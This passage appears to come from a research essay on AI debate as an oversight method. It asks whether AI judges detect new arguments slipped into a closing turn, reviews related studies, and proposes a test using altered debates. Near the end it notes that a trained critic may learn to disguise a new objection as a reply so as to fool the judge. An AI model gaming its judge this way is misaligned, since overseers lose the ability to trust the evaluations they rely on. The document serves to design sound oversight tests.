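No published test appears to examine whether AI judges can detect new arguments in a closing turn, or whether they obey an instruction to disregard them. Designers therefore can't yet use the thresholds above to choose a rule, because nobody has measured *d* or the rate of wrongful findings.

The closest studies don't measure how well judges detect departures from the format. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested AI judges on more than 600 debate speeches that people had already rated. The strongest judges often agreed with people about which speeches were better, though they tended to give lower scores. But a judge can rate a speech without comparing it with earlier turns to see whether an argument is new.

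*Debatrix* (2024) describes an AI judge that analyses a debate one speech at a time and keeps notes on each speech. Comparing each new speech with these notes could help the judge detect late arguments. In the standard version, however, the notes replace the original speeches. If they left out a minor point from the first speech, the judge might wrongly treat it as new when it came up again.

AI judges can disagree even with detailed instructions. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 policy debates between ten models and had a panel of six AI judges decide them. The panel consisted of two copies each of three models, all given a long prompt on how to assess evidence, rebuttals and unanswered arguments. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates. The opposition won 71.7%, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics.

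Prasad and Nguyen couldn't explain this bias and didn't use the verdicts for their main findings. The opposition didn't have more information, because the debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, but it may have benefited from coming second on the page in each round. The debates were about policy questions without an answer key, and judges might agree more often about whether an argument is new than about who won.

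The same experiment shows that the rules debaters are given can differ from the ones that decide a debate. The debaters' prompts said that judges would discount late replies in the final speech and treat unanswered arguments as conceded. The judges' prompt had no rule about late replies, and told judges to consider how strong an unanswered argument was in the first place. Because the debaters were untrained models, the mismatch affected only what they were told to expect, but in training, debaters would learn whatever the judge actually rewarded.

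A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could take debates in which the critic raises an objection in its first turn, and make copies with the objection moved to the last turn. Asking the judge which closing statements contain a new argument would measure how often it detects one and how often it wrongly reports one. To test whether the judge disregards late objections, the researcher could compare its verdicts on the late copies with its verdicts on copies that leave the objection out. If it does, the two sets of verdicts should be about the same.

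The altered debates could also be used to train the judge, since the researcher knows which objections came late. But a judge that passes the test on these debates may fail to catch a trained critic that has learned to disguise a new objection as a reply. The researcher would need to repeat the test with transcripts from later in training, which people would have to label by hand.
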